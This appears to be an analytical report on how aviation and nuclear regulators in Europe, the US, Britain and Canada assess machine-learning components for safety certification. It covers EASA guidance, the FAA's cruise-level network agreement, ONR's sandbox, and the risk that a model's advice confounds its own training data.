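EASA has so far kept learned components out of the most critical functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote its position that it will initially accept only applications whose "AI/ML constituents do not include IDAL A or B" items, which must be developed to the two highest levels of rigour. They add that an applicant cannot claim a lower level for an ML component merely because it is a small part of a larger system.

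The NPA keeps a limit on criticality but may set it at a different level. EASA told Halldale that the proposal initially limits the criticality of AI systems and prohibits learning during operation in safety-related ones. According to 120magl, it excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and uses assurance levels AL2 to AL6 for the rest. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the planned industry standard, matches AL3 to level C. If the NPA uses the same scale, AL2 corresponds to level B, and the proposal would exclude only level A. It would then cover components whose failure could be hazardous, for example by overloading the crew.

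EASA does not appear to have announced approval of any ML component yet. In October 2024 its AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said the agency had a framework that would allow a first Level 1 certification in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's overview for the September 2026 conference lists its papers, proposals and research but no approved component. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, still describes the field as having no available certification process. The European framework is therefore largely untested, and nobody outside the current projects can tell how strictly EASA will apply it.

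### The planned industry standard

Applicants will also need an agreed method for this work, like the one DO-178C provides for ordinary software. The EUROCAE and SAE committee that produced the 2021 statement of concerns is writing one, ED-324/ARP6983. It covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and ground-based air traffic systems. The first issue applies only to models that learn from labelled examples and are frozen before use. It does not cover levels above C, human factors or information security.

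The standard introduces the "ML constituent", which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. For the corrosion model, the constituent would include the program that turns raw flight records into an average humidity. Including this program matters because if it mixes up two airports, even a perfectly trained network will give wrong forecasts. The constituent can span several pieces of software and hardware or form part of a single piece.

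Work on the constituent starts from the conventional safety assessment, which remains largely unchanged. The developer writes the constituent's requirements and outlines its architecture, then prepares the data and designs the model. Validation checks that the requirements are correct and complete, and verification checks that the datasets and the trained model meet them. For the corrosion model, validation would check whether a 5% error rate is acceptable, and verification whether the model achieves it.

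The developer then implements the model under the existing standards for software and hardware, including DO-178C. Compliance with those standards can't establish whether the final program still behaves like the trained model, so engineers have to check this after putting the parts together. That closes part of the gap in the airport-sign project, where training broke the link from requirements to code. The new standard calls for evidence about the data and the behaviour of the whole model, rather than a link from requirements to individual weights.

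In August 2025 the committee was dealing with about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. The target has since moved to 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, which still lists the standard as a draft. Supporting information, worked use cases and a study of reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027. The committee also plans a second issue of the standard that covers more techniques.

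Publication alone will not make the standard an accepted means of compliance. EASA wants it to keep covering both aircraft and air traffic systems and to reflect a wide range of industry practice. EASA has also worried that the standard might come too late for the NPA's rulemaking. The FAA objects that it focuses more on the development process than on the finished model.

The committee writes in its slides that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". On this view, a corrosion model is safe enough if its error rate stays below a limit derived from the safety assessment. This definition is reasonable for a runway detector, but the error rate of a model that influences inspections can change as soon as the airline starts using it.

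### Causes, correlations and bias

None of the DM and LM objectives described above requires a causal account of why a model should be right. When Bezzecchi and colleagues write about causes, they mean the root causes of anomalies, which engineers can look for by tracing a model back through its training and data. They describe a model's logic as coming from "learnt correlations", but they contrast these with requirements that people wrote, not with causes.

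The word "bias" appears more often, with several meanings. Issue 02 lists bias in the datasets as a problem for data management to address. It also mentions the trade-off between bias and variance in the model, where bias is the error of a model too simple to fit the real pattern and variance is the error of a model that changes too much with the particular training records. Objective ET-04 of the ethics assessment covers unfair bias. A developer could work through all three and still miss confounding by action.

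Suppose the airline used to inspect its coastal aircraft every year, renewing their protective coating each time, and its inland aircraft every two years. Inspectors found excessive corrosion in 2% of coastal inspections and 5% of inland ones. The model learns to associate nights near the sea with lower risk, which is correct for these records. The planner then extends the coastal inspection interval to three years, and the coating that had kept the corrosion down wears out.

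The generalisation bound of 4.9% gives no protection, because it applies to new records collected in the same way as the old ones. The model is stable, its data are accurately labelled, and the airline has many records for every common combination of the five conditions, but those conditions do not include the time since the last coating.

If the developer had included coating age in the ODD, the check for gaps would have found no data for coastal aircraft with three-year-old coatings. EASA's data objectives can expose this kind of gap only if someone has already identified coating age as a relevant condition. They also can't reveal whether the airline renewed some coatings early because the metal already looked bad.

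Engineers can also put causal knowledge into the requirements. An engineer who knows that salt speeds up corrosion could require that more nights near the sea never lower the forecast, all else being equal. The model would then fail verification. This resembles the NRC's check that a formula behaves in a physically reasonable way, but the engineer has to think of the requirement first.

The AI Act comes closer to the problem. Article 10, as quoted in Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, requires an examination for biases likely to affect health and safety, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The corrosion forecasts influence their own future inputs, because they determine which aircraft the airline inspects and so which records it will have next year. An assessor could use this clause to ask how past inspections shaped the data, but it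 does not specify a causal analysis or an experiment. Waller, who represents EASA in Southeast Asia, places the clause on a slide about the ethics assessment, which suggests that EASA may treat it mainly as a question of fairness.

EASA's list of general questions for other authorities includes "What decision or action may it influence?" An assessor who pursued that question with the corrosion model would soon ask what happens to an aircraft when the airline postpones its inspection. The guidance also allows the assessor to demand causal evidence at that point, but an assessor who didn't pursue the question could accept the test results.

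One idea in Proposed Issue 03 depends on a causal claim. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA proposes to let an applicant use an assurance level one step lower if the applicant can show that the AI makes operations safer overall. An EASA board would decide, and the reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failures. To show this, the applicant would have to compare operations with and without the component. The applicant would therefore need causal evidence to get the lower level, although the numbered objectives do not require it for ordinary approval.

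The same proposal would let applicants gather experience in "shadow operations", where the component runs on real data but nobody acts on its output. This is a safe way to find gaps in the ODD and errors in the forecasts. An airline could run the corrosion model this way for years and learn how well it predicts what inspectors find under the existing schedule, but not how coastal aircraft fare when their inspections come two years later.

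## What has the US aviation regulator accepted?

In the best-documented American case, the FAA has agreed with Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, on how to show that a neural network meets the safety rules. The network recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The FAA is working from single projects towards general policy, whereas EASA wrote general guidance first and planned to approve products later.

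The FAA set out this plan in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in August 2024. A committee of outside advisers had asked for a roadmap in 2022, according to *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, a set of slides by Trung Pham (2024), the agency's chief adviser on AI. The roadmap, as quoted by Adams in *I'm Here to Learn*, gives the reason: "The industry lacks a method for the safety assurance of AI."

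The roadmap sets out principles rather than rules, and Bezzecchi and colleagues list seven. The FAA wants to keep existing methods unless they are clearly inadequate, start with less critical functions, and gain early experience where the risk is low, for example with drones. It treats AI as a component and holds the designers accountable for it. The first approvals will cover only models that stay fixed after training. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that applicants will have to show that AI decisions are traceable to requirements and that people can understand or oversee them. Accepting oversight in place of understanding makes the second requirement much easier to meet, since a pilot can oversee a recommendation without knowing how a network produced it.

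### The Recommended Cruise Level function

Collins calls its function Recommended Cruise Level (RCL). A conventional algorithm can already find the best altitude, but it needs a lot of computation, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network. Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at the company, told an industry panel that the function "wasn't a new capability" and that the aim was to test the certification path (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*).

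Altitude affects fuel use in two opposing ways. Thin air offers less resistance, but it also gives the wings less support, so a heavy aircraft has to fly with its nose higher, which adds drag. An algorithm can calculate the fuel needed at each available level and pick the lowest figure. For a 60-tonne aircraft, the next hour might take 2,480 kg at 33,000 feet, 2,410 kg at 35,000, 2,390 kg at 37,000 and 2,440 kg at 39,000, so the algorithm would recommend 37,000 feet. (These figures, and the others about altitude and fuel below, are illustrative.)

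Such an algorithm uses known physics to calculate what would happen if the pilot flew at each level. A network that accurately reproduces the algorithm inherits its causal justification, just as the network trained on a table of evasive manoeuvres inherits the table's.

Engineers can also check the network against the algorithm on as many inputs as they like. For example, thirty weights, twenty temperatures, twenty wind speeds and ten airspeeds make 120,000 combinations. At one second each, the algorithm would need about 33 hours to produce all the reference answers. Its slowness, which made it awkward to use on board, hardly matters on the ground. However, the check will not reveal errors in the algorithm itself. If the algorithm's drag figures are wrong, a network that reproduces it accurately will be wrong in the same way.

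Collins and the FAA deliberately chose a function with little potential for harm. RCL only advises the pilot, who makes the decision, so it needs development assurance level D, the lowest level at which a failure has any safety effect. A bad recommendation would usually waste fuel.

### What the FAA and Collins agreed

When a project raises a question that existing guidance does not answer, the FAA can open an issue paper. This document records the question, the positions of the FAA and the applicant, and the conclusion. Collins began with a white paper that covered three subjects:

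- the network's design and intended use, including its operational design domain (ODD)
- the training data, how the company collected and curated them, and the training procedure, with its tools and parameter choices
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability

Ford said the work with the FAA took more than a year. It ended with an approved issue paper, number SP06883WI-Q, which sets out how these kinds of evidence can show that the RCL network complies with the airworthiness requirements. The agreement applies to several Technical Standard Orders (TSOs), the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment.

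Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe the agreement only in outline. They give no error limit, number of test cases or network size, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding it is. They conclude that the project showed that novel ML algorithms "can be certified under existing processes", but this goes further than the facts they report, because an agreed means of compliance is not a certificate. Collins still has to show that finished equipment complies before the FAA authorises it under a TSO, and installing it in an aircraft requires a further approval. The FAA does not appear to have announced approval of any equipment containing the network.

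Level D also limits what the agreement shows. Dmitriev and colleagues had already found, with their airport-sign network, that Level D does not require tracing requirements down to individual weights, so the FAA did not have to decide what should replace that tracing in a more critical system. It did ask for evidence about the data and training, and it did not relax its requirements even though the network was a small part of a larger piece of software.

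### No general policy in 2026

The FAA does not appear to have issued a certification policy on machine learning in 2026. Its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on any subject on 28 September 2026. According to Urban Air Mobility News, the agency had expected to publish a statement towards the end of 2024 telling applicants to disclose any use of AI and discuss a certification path early. Head (2025) reported in The Air Current that it was also preparing a framework of principles and definitions for highly automated aircraft. The US Department of Transportation (2026), the FAA's parent department, adopted an AI policy in July, but it governs how the department's own staff use AI.

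People in the field disagree about how much new policy the FAA needs. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which covers research from 2021 to 2024, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. AIA, the American aerospace industry's trade association, wants new rules only where regulators find gaps. The RCL agreement supports AIA's view for a simple Level D function, but it is weak evidence about more critical functions, because the gaps engineers have found in DO-178C mostly appear above Level D.

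### Six characteristics of a finished model

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics it wants applicants to use when writing requirements for a learned model. Applicants would then provide evidence that the deployed system meets those requirements. Pham told Adams that developers cannot state the engineering characteristics of a learned component, or even describe its function, because it lacks explainability. The FAA is therefore trying to get this information from the data.

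The definitions below paraphrase Bezzecchi and colleagues' list. The examples assume that the network outputs an altitude in feet, which another program then rounds to an available level.

| Characteristic | Definition | Example for a cruise-level network |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the expected output in the modelling data | On those data, the network is within 200 feet of the algorithm on average |
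| Behaviour | What the model outputs: intended behaviour inside the ODD, unintended behaviour outside it | If the ODD covers 40 to 80 tonnes, any output for 90 tonnes is unintended |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions | On new cases, the average error is 250 feet |
| Level of confidence | A quantitative statistical assessment of how good the output is | Engineers are 95% confident that at least 99% of new cases are within 1,000 feet |
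| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | One extra tonne lowers the recommendation by 350 feet |
| Data completeness | The modelling data cover all valid input values | The data include light and heavy aircraft on both hot and cold days |

To support the confidence statement in the table, 299 randomly chosen new cases would all have to be within 1,000 feet. If more than 1% of all cases fell outside that limit, the chance of finding none of them in a sample of 299 would be below 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%.

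The FAA's definition of unintended behaviour excludes faults that occur in ordinary operation, which DO-178C covers. A forgotten `maintenance_mode` condition in the cabin-pressure horn is an unintended function under DO-178C even though it acts in ordinary flight. But if a network gives absurd answers for a narrow band of weights inside its ODD, the FAA's definition classes this as an error, not an unintended behaviour. An average over the whole ODD could easily hide that error.

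Completeness is the hardest to show. Pham told Adams that data have to be complete, "but nobody knows how to assure that completeness requirement". Collins has an unusual advantage because engineers can fill any gap they find by running the algorithm.

None of the six addresses whether the output will stay right when someone acts on it. For example, suppose a company that has no altitude algorithm trains a network on airline records to predict fuel use from altitude. In the records, heavy aircraft cruise at 33,000 feet and burn 2,900 kg an hour, while light ones cruise at 37,000 feet and burn 2,300 kg. The network predicts both figures well, so climbing 4,000 feet appears to save 600 kg an hour. But weight is a confounder. A heavy aircraft that climbed to 37,000 feet would burn 3,000 kg an hour, 100 kg more than at 33,000 feet.

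This network could score well on precision, expected error and confidence, because the held-back records would contain the same pattern. Its data would also be complete if altitude were the only declared input, just as the corrosion data had no obvious gaps when the ODD left out coating age.

Sensitivity comes closest to a causal measure. An engineer changes one input, holds the rest fixed and sees how the output changes. This is an experiment on the model, so someone must then compare the result with how the aircraft would respond. Collins can use the algorithm for that comparison, but the company with only airline records would need test flights or an engineer who knows the physics.

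Another part of the FAA's AI work does address causes. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems* (Pham, 2025) proposes using machine learning to extract correlations and cause-and-effect relations from safety reports, then building fault trees from them to give early warning of accidents. Unlike a table of fuel records, accident reports often contain investigators' findings about causes, which software could collect.

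### The finished model or the process behind it?

The FAA emphasizes measuring the model, which is why it objects that the planned industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, covers the development process more than the finished model. In his slides, Pham supports this emphasis by arguing that engineers derive a component's requirements from the system around it, whatever technique the developer chooses, so verification of those requirements should not depend on the technique either. For example, the pilot needs the right altitude whether a network or an algorithm supplies it.

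Pham also divides responsibility differently from EASA. He assigns learning assurance to the developers of the training software, the model's functionality and behaviour to the model's developers, the final software to those who implement the model, and the safety of the aircraft to the applicant.

The SAE International and EUROCAE committee behind the standard replied at an FAA meeting in August 2025 that the draft also sets performance requirements, which come from the system level, and adjusts the amount of evidence to the severity of a failure. The committee argues that a controlled process is also needed because it limits development errors and unintended behaviour. It agrees with the FAA that a deployed model is simply software, which is either correct and qualified or not.

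A stronger reply is that people can trust measurements of a finished model only if they know how the developer made it. An error rate of 1% means little if the developer tried fifty versions on the same test data and picked the best. The FAA accepts development assurance for ordinary software on similar grounds.

On RCL, the FAA's argument is the more convincing one. An assessor who doubted the training process could generate new cases with the algorithm and test the network on them. With a model trained on operating records, the assessor would also need to know who made the recorded decisions and why. The assessor may not be able to learn this from the finished records, as Gustavsson and colleagues showed for plants under feedback control, but could learn it from documentation of the process if someone asked for it.

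### Overarching Properties

The FAA and NASA are considering a more general alternative for software that existing standards do not suit. It replaces detailed objectives with three Overarching Properties that any product must have. Intent means engineers have specified the behaviour people need. Correctness means the product does what the engineers specified under foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity means anything in the product beyond the specification does no unacceptable harm.

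The cabin-pressure horn satisfies intent if 10,000 feet is the right altitude for a warning, and correctness if it sounds at that altitude. The forgotten maintenance condition could violate innocuity. A neural network has no separate line of code for a reviewer to question, so an argument for its innocuity has to cover everything the network might output.

Researchers at GE tested the idea on a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway centre line after touchdown. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes cameras on the nose and both wings, and a network that estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. A flight management system and autopilot then steer. One version has a pilot who can override them, and the other has no pilot.

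An earlier phase of the project covered a Level D function, whose failure would have minor consequences. This time the researchers assumed Level A, the level for catastrophic failures, to test their arguments harder. They identified ways the network could fail, traced the effects up to the aircraft, and wrote requirements to control them, including one for the flight management system that receives the network's output. For each property, they built an argument from stated premises, such as claims about the data or the operating conditions, which engineers must support with evidence.

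The FAA sponsored this work, but the report carries a notice that it is not FAA policy. Paul and colleagues consider the approach promising but say it needs more work to be robust and practical. An argument can organise evidence but does not supply it, and at Level A the premises about the network would need far stronger support than the FAA has had to consider for RCL.

Still, Overarching Properties give an assessor a better basis for raising causal questions than DO-178C does, because DO-178C takes the requirements as given. The chemical plant's model of pressure excursions would fail the intent property, because its requirement did not cover what the manager needed to know. An assessor could reject the model on that ground without finding any errors in its predictions. But the property does not specify what evidence would be enough, and an assessor who did not know about confounding might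 see nothing wrong with the requirement.

### NASA's list of evidence

NASA researchers have tried to specify the evidence more closely, to help the FAA write guidance. The minimum list in Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, includes:

- requirements that state the intended function, safety constraints and operating environment
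- the model's performance, complexity and design, and the choice of learning algorithm
- proof that the model performs as required during development, after training, and after conversion into the program that will run on the aircraft
- evidence on how developers implemented the model and integrated it into the component and the larger system
- verification and validation of all of these

The researchers also want data that are representative, relevant, complete and accurate. They do not say how much evidence would be enough for a given level of criticality. They admit that the usual performance measures do not readily relate to safety objectives. For instance, an average altitude error of 250 feet is hard to convert into a probability of harm per flight hour.

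Much of the evidence concerns generalisation. Agogino and colleagues define the generalisation gap as the difference between a model's performance in use and on the training data. Developers estimate it with a test set. If a model makes errors on 2.0% of training cases and 2.6% of test cases, the estimated gap is 0.6 percentage points. The researchers suggest confirming the estimate with data gathered in service.

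They define robustness as keeping the intended behaviour when inputs vary within set bounds. They make a sensible exception for decision boundaries, where a sudden change in the output is correct. For example, at some weight, 35,000 and 37,000 feet are equally good recommendations, and a slightly heavier aircraft should get the lower one.

Agogino and colleagues also discuss distribution shift, in which a model meets inputs unlike its training data, for example because the weather or time of day is different. Confounding by action can cause harm without this shift. When the plant manager withdraws operators, the mix of severe and moderate excursions may stay the same, in which case a monitor for unfamiliar inputs would detect none. NASA's minimum list includes no causal analysis that would predict the extra releases.

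### Networks with no algorithm to copy

The RCL agreement shows that the FAA will accept a neural network in a minor advisory role without an account of what each weight does. But engineers already knew how to calculate the answer, so the agreement does not show that the FAA would accept a network without causal justification.

Many of the networks that companies want to use have no such algorithm behind them. Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, told the panel Evans covered that it uses machine learning for navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. Daedalean, a developer of vision systems for aircraft, reports that the FAA opened an issue paper in April 2022 for the company's network that detects other aircraft in camera images. A newly opened issue paper may only define the question. Daedalean was aiming for Level C certification in 2023.

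A traffic detector can still be checked against a reference, because investigators can establish whether another aircraft was there, but they have to collect each reference answer from the real world. Jon Damush, one of Evans's panellists, recalled that Iris Automation flew more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train such a system. A slow altitude algorithm could produce 120,000 reference answers, about seven times as many, in a day and a half. The flights also cannot safely include many near-collisions.

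Predicting engine failures would be even harder because, as with the overheating batches, acting on a warning makes it difficult to tell whether the warning was right. Once the airline removes an engine, it can't see whether that engine would have failed in service. It could run some of the removed engines on a test stand until they broke, but that is expensive.

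## What do nuclear regulators expect of machine learning in a safety case?

Nuclear operators want to use machine learning for some of the same jobs as airlines do, such as detecting that a pump has begun to fail or deciding which maintenance can wait. British, American and Canadian regulators have published joint principles for these uses, and the British regulator has examined several of them with operators. The regulators doubt that anyone can yet estimate how often a machine learning component will fail when it is needed, so they rely mainly on the equipment and people around it for safety.

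### Goals in Britain, rules in the United States

British nuclear law mostly sets out what operators must achieve and lets them choose how. The operator writes a safety case to show that it has made risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), the same test that English law applies to chemical sites. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) then assesses the case.

*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which ONR commissioned from the consultancy Adelard, describes the safety case for a computer-based system as having two parts. The operator shows that it followed good practice at every stage, from specification to commissioning, and independent assessors examine whether the finished system is fit for its purpose. Both parts are harder with a learned component. Good practice for ordinary software works because each stage can reveal mistakes made in earlier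 ones, but nobody can inspect a network's weights for a mistake in its data. The assessors can still check the program for run-time errors, but they mostly have to rely on tests to find out what the network has learned.

American rules specify more in advance. For newer reactors, federal regulations require the systems that shut the reactor down to meet an engineering standard, IEEE 603. The standard is based on the single-failure criterion, under which no single failure may stop a safety system from doing its job. Designers often use four channels, each with its own sensor, and shut the reactor down when any two detect a problem. If one channel is out for maintenance and another fails, the remaining two are enough. But four copies of the same neural network could all make the same mistake at once, as could identical software on an aircraft's computers. The single-failure criterion alone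 does not address this risk, so designers have to consider common causes of failure separately.

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) argues that goals suit new technology better than detailed rules, which take time to mature. Goals make it easier to propose something new, but inspectors who judge a goal-setting case still rely on established good practice, and ONR acknowledges that good practice for AI has not yet been through extensive use and regulatory scrutiny. A British operator therefore does not have to follow rules that don't fit, but has to work out and defend an argument that few others have made.

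### Consequence and autonomy

*Considerations for developing artificial intelligence systems in nuclear applications* (2024), by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), ONR and NRC, sorts uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how autonomous the AI is. The paper is neither a requirement nor official guidance, and a use that one regulator accepts may not satisfy the others.

| | People decide, with help from the AI | The AI decides, under supervision or alone |
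|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | Region 1: operators may have more freedom to deploy it | Region 2: operators have to maintain the model and control changes to it |
| **Failure could seriously affect safety** | Region 3: for example, a tool that helps engineers maintain safety systems | Region 4: for example, AI-optimised control or protection |

In region 3, someone can check the output before anyone acts on it, and the regulators want a robust process for that check. In region 4, there may be no time to check, so either the AI has to work or a more robust system has to limit the damage.

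This is a sensible way to grade supervision, but it doesn't measure how much causal support a model needs. Suppose a network reads a pressure gauge through a camera and shuts the reactor down when the pressure is too high. The network belongs in region 4, but it only has to detect high pressure, because engineers already know what a shutdown does. A model that advises people to skip maintenance leaves the decision to them, but its advice is right only if the equipment will keep working without that maintenance.

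The regulators give an example of such an adviser. A model that nobody would have classed as a safety system analyses maintenance records for a nuclear plant's turbine and recommends doing some tasks less often. Unexpected turbine stops then become more frequent, and each one leads to a reactor shutdown, so the shutdown system has to work more often than it should. Suppose unexpected stops rise from one every two years to two a year, and the shutdown system fails once in 100,000 demands. The expected number of failed shutdowns rises from 5 to 20 per million years, although the shutdown system is as reliable as before.

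The three regulators trace what happens after the plant follows bad advice, but they do not discuss why the advice might be bad. One possible reason is that maintenance records have the same flaw as the records of pressure excursions. If mechanics greased a bearing every month and it never failed, a model could learn from the records that the bearing hardly needs attention.

### Can anyone state a failure probability?

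According to the three regulators, nobody can yet calculate how likely an AI component is to fail. This appears to contradict the NRC's practice of setting limits from the measured errors of fitted boiling formulas. The paper's acknowledgements include Joshua Kaizer, the NRC staff member who led the work on the framework for those formulas.

The two positions are compatible if the paper is about failures in service. A test set measures the error rate on cases like those it contains. A fault tree requires the probability that the component fails when it is needed, which may be during an accident or after a sensor has broken. Test data contain few such cases. The boiling tests largely avoid this problem because engineers deliberately drive the test bundle to the dangerous condition. The regulators' statement is too broad for a narrow task with plenty of realistic tests, but fair for most of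 the uses that operators propose.

Researchers at Adelard similarly consider it infeasible at present to show that a learned component is as reliable as conventional software, except in the simplest applications. They also warn against relying on the confidence score that many models attach to their answers, since there is little evidence that a score of 95% means the answer has a 95% chance of being right.

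The regulators' main alternative is to contain the model with conventional equipment. For example, a model might adjust the speed of a pump to save energy while a simple circuit keeps the speed between 80% and 90% of its maximum. If every speed in that range is safe, and so is switching rapidly between them, the engineers can assume that the model always fails, so they don't need its failure probability.

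Adelard points out that a random number generator would pass the same test, so the operator also has to show that the model does the job better than an ordinary controller. Containment is also much less useful when the model is itself a safety measure. If a model is supposed to shut the reactor down, its most dangerous failure is to do nothing, and limiting its output can't make that safe. A conventional system could shut the reactor down instead, but if it can recognise every situation that requires a shutdown, the plant hardly needs the model for safety.

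Containment applies a wider nuclear principle called defence in depth. Plants have several layers of protection so that safety never depends on any single one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes five: preventing faults, controlling those that occur, stopping them from becoming severe accidents, limiting severe accidents, and protecting the public from any release. The layers have to be independent, as the shared sensor in the pressure-trip example showed.

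Operators can also stop being an independent check on a neural network. The three regulators observe that reactor operators can memorise the logic of an ordinary control circuit and notice when it misbehaves, but cannot do this with a neural network. If the network is usually right, they may stop checking it. An analyst who gave the operator a separate branch in the fault tree would then count the same protection twice.

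Where no standard covers a proposed use, the regulators recommend a gap analysis. Their example is a plant proposing an AI system that advises operators in the control room. The plant would start with existing standards for control rooms, software and the classification of safety functions, and list what they fail to cover because the system learns from data. The plant would then find a way to manage each remaining risk. The regulators did not expect specific nuclear standards for AI in the near future.

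### ONR's sandbox

From September 2025 to March 2026, ONR tested this kind of reasoning in a regulatory sandbox, a series of workshops in which regulators and companies examine a proposed technology before anyone seeks permission to use it. The project covered four applications from different operators, each for either inspecting welds or characterising radioactive waste. All used supervised learning on images or video, and none would continue learning in service.

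| Use | What the model does | Target | Other protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray images of welds | Detects defects and decides which ones matter | Finds 90% of the defects that need action, with 95% confidence | A radiographer reviews those defects and samples the other images |
| Radioactive sludge | Advises how full to fill a storage skip | Characterises at least two of every three drops correctly | Qualified staff decide |
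| Mixed solid waste | Detects particular items for sorting | No waste in the wrong category; the model now detects about 80% of items | A gamma detector checks the items that the model identifies |

A person currently examines every weld image. Under the proposal, a radiographer would see every image in which the model flags a serious defect, but only a sample of the rest. The model would therefore detect defects and also determine which images may go unexamined.

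The 90% target is the current industry standard, and a model could meet it with few tests. By the same arithmetic as for the cruise-level network, it would be enough to find all 29 defects in a random sample (0.9²⁹ = 0.047). If the model missed one, it would have to find the other 45 in a sample of 46. But if 25 of the 29 defects were pores, the test would be a poor measure of how well the model finds places where the metal has failed to fuse.

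Suppose a plant has 10,000 images, of which 100 show serious defects. A model that finds 90% of them misses 10. If a radiographer samples 5% of the images the model clears, the sample will contain an average of 0.5 missed defects, so nine or ten will usually remain in the plant. Adelard suggests a more cautious use of AI, in which a person still does the whole task and the model raises an alert when its result differs. If the person and the model each missed 10% of defects independently, only one defect would remain on average. In practice, both would probably struggle with the faintest defects, so more would remain.

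The developers in ONR's annex train and test their models only on images of defects. Testing this way can measure how many defects a model finds but not how often it would flag a sound weld, so a model that flagged every image would get a perfect score. ONR discusses the balance between false alarms, which cause extra work, and missed defects, which threaten safety. The developers will need images of sound welds to balance the two.

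Defects are also scarce because manufacturing quality is high, so developers may turn to artificial images or images from other applications. Either could introduce a shortcut. Adelard describes a medical model that learns to recognise a hospital's name on X-rays because most of the positive cases came from that hospital. A weld model could make the same mistake if most of the defects in its training data came from one workshop.

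Measuring sludge has the strongest causal support of the three uses, although here the model advises. A camera films drops of sludge, and the network outlines each drop. Established algorithms then calculate the sludge's resistance to flow from the drop's changing shape. The developers will probably train the network on a test rig, using materials whose properties they know. As in the boiling experiments, they set the conditions themselves, so an operator's past decisions cannot distort the data. They still have to show that real sludge looks and behaves enough like the test materials.

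Judging drops in sets of three helps only if the errors are independent. A model that is right 80% of the time would then be right on at least two of the three drops in 3 × 0.8² − 2 × 0.8³ = 90% of sets. But if poor lighting caused an error on one drop, it would probably cause errors on the other two.

The manual process for sorting mixed waste combines careful inspection with a gamma check and has put no waste in the wrong category. The proposed model would replace the visual inspection, and a conventional gamma detector would verify the items the model identifies. If the detector checks only those items, it can catch false identifications but not the items the model misses. A lightly contaminated item missed among more radioactive waste takes up expensive storage, while a more radioactive item missed among lightly contaminated waste could go to the wrong disposal site. Once a machine sorts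 waste automatically on the model's output, the model in effect controls the sorting, although the causal link from a correct identification to the right container is simple.

### The mock cases and what they left open

For these uses, the participants drafted mock assurance cases, which had three main claims:

- The requirements for the system are sufficiently defined.
- The system meets them at first.
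- The system will go on meeting them.

They then looked at what evidence each claim would need and whether it was likely to exist. For weld inspection, the first claim would need a definition of a serious defect and an acceptable rate of false alarms. The second would need tests on welds like those in the plant. The third would need a way to notice, for example, that a new X-ray machine had changed the images.

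ONR found gaps under all three claims. AI can fail in less predictable ways than ordinary software, and engineers cannot always define its behaviour fully in advance. When requirements are incomplete, a risk assessment has no clear basis for deciding what counts as a failure. There is also no agreed set of evidence, so in the near term it will probably have to be defined separately for each application. The operator also needs a method for deciding how much to retest after the model or its surroundings change.

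Nuclear operators have few staff who can judge a supplier's model, and suppliers may refuse to share training data they regard as their property, but the operator remains legally responsible. Staff may also lose the skills they need to take over when the model fails.

None of the three claims mentions causes, but an assessor can raise them under the first, much as under the intent property in the American Overarching Properties. For example, a requirement to predict which turbine parts rarely fail is not sufficiently defined if the plant's operators want to know which parts they can stop maintaining, since maintenance may be the reason a part rarely fails.

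Overall, ONR found "no fundamental reasons" why the proposed concepts would be incompatible with British regulation. It based this finding on limited information and added that safety would depend on each system's detailed design and on how the operator used it. When it published the results, ONR (2026) explained that the finding is not a formal regulatory position and that a separate team would assess any real application.

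The finding is credible because it is modest. In some of the applications, the model played only a small part and later steps would catch some of its mistakes, so the workshops provide little evidence about models on which safety mostly depends. ONR's summary of its commissioned research is more pessimistic about those models. Where failure would have serious consequences, researchers have not yet found suitable ways to assure safety. ONR also sees signs that a well-chosen system design may make an adequate safety case possible for some applications.

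An earlier sandbox, in 2023, covered plant maintenance and robots working in confined spaces, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*. The three regulators later used a similar example, a robot that handles radioactive material in a sealed glove box. The robot might damage the box, but the regulators could tolerate its failures if that risk is negligible compared with the radiation dose it spares workers. Here a model that acts can be easier to justify than one that advises on turbine maintenance, because engineers know how using the robot reduces the dose and can physically limit what it does.

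ONR planned to finish a handbook on running sandboxes by the end of 2026 and to review the project's results in early 2027. The IAEA is preparing a technical document on the safety and security of AI in nuclear plants.

### RegLab and the limits of explanations

In its first cycle, an international project called RegLab examined an AI system for monitoring a working reactor, a task that none of ONR's 2026 applications involved. The system looks for anomalies in a plant's data in real time. The NRC, ONR and regulators or technical organisations in five other countries supported the work. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the participants developed a hypothetical use for the system and then a mock case covering safety, security, safeguards against the diversion of nuclear material, and environmental protection.

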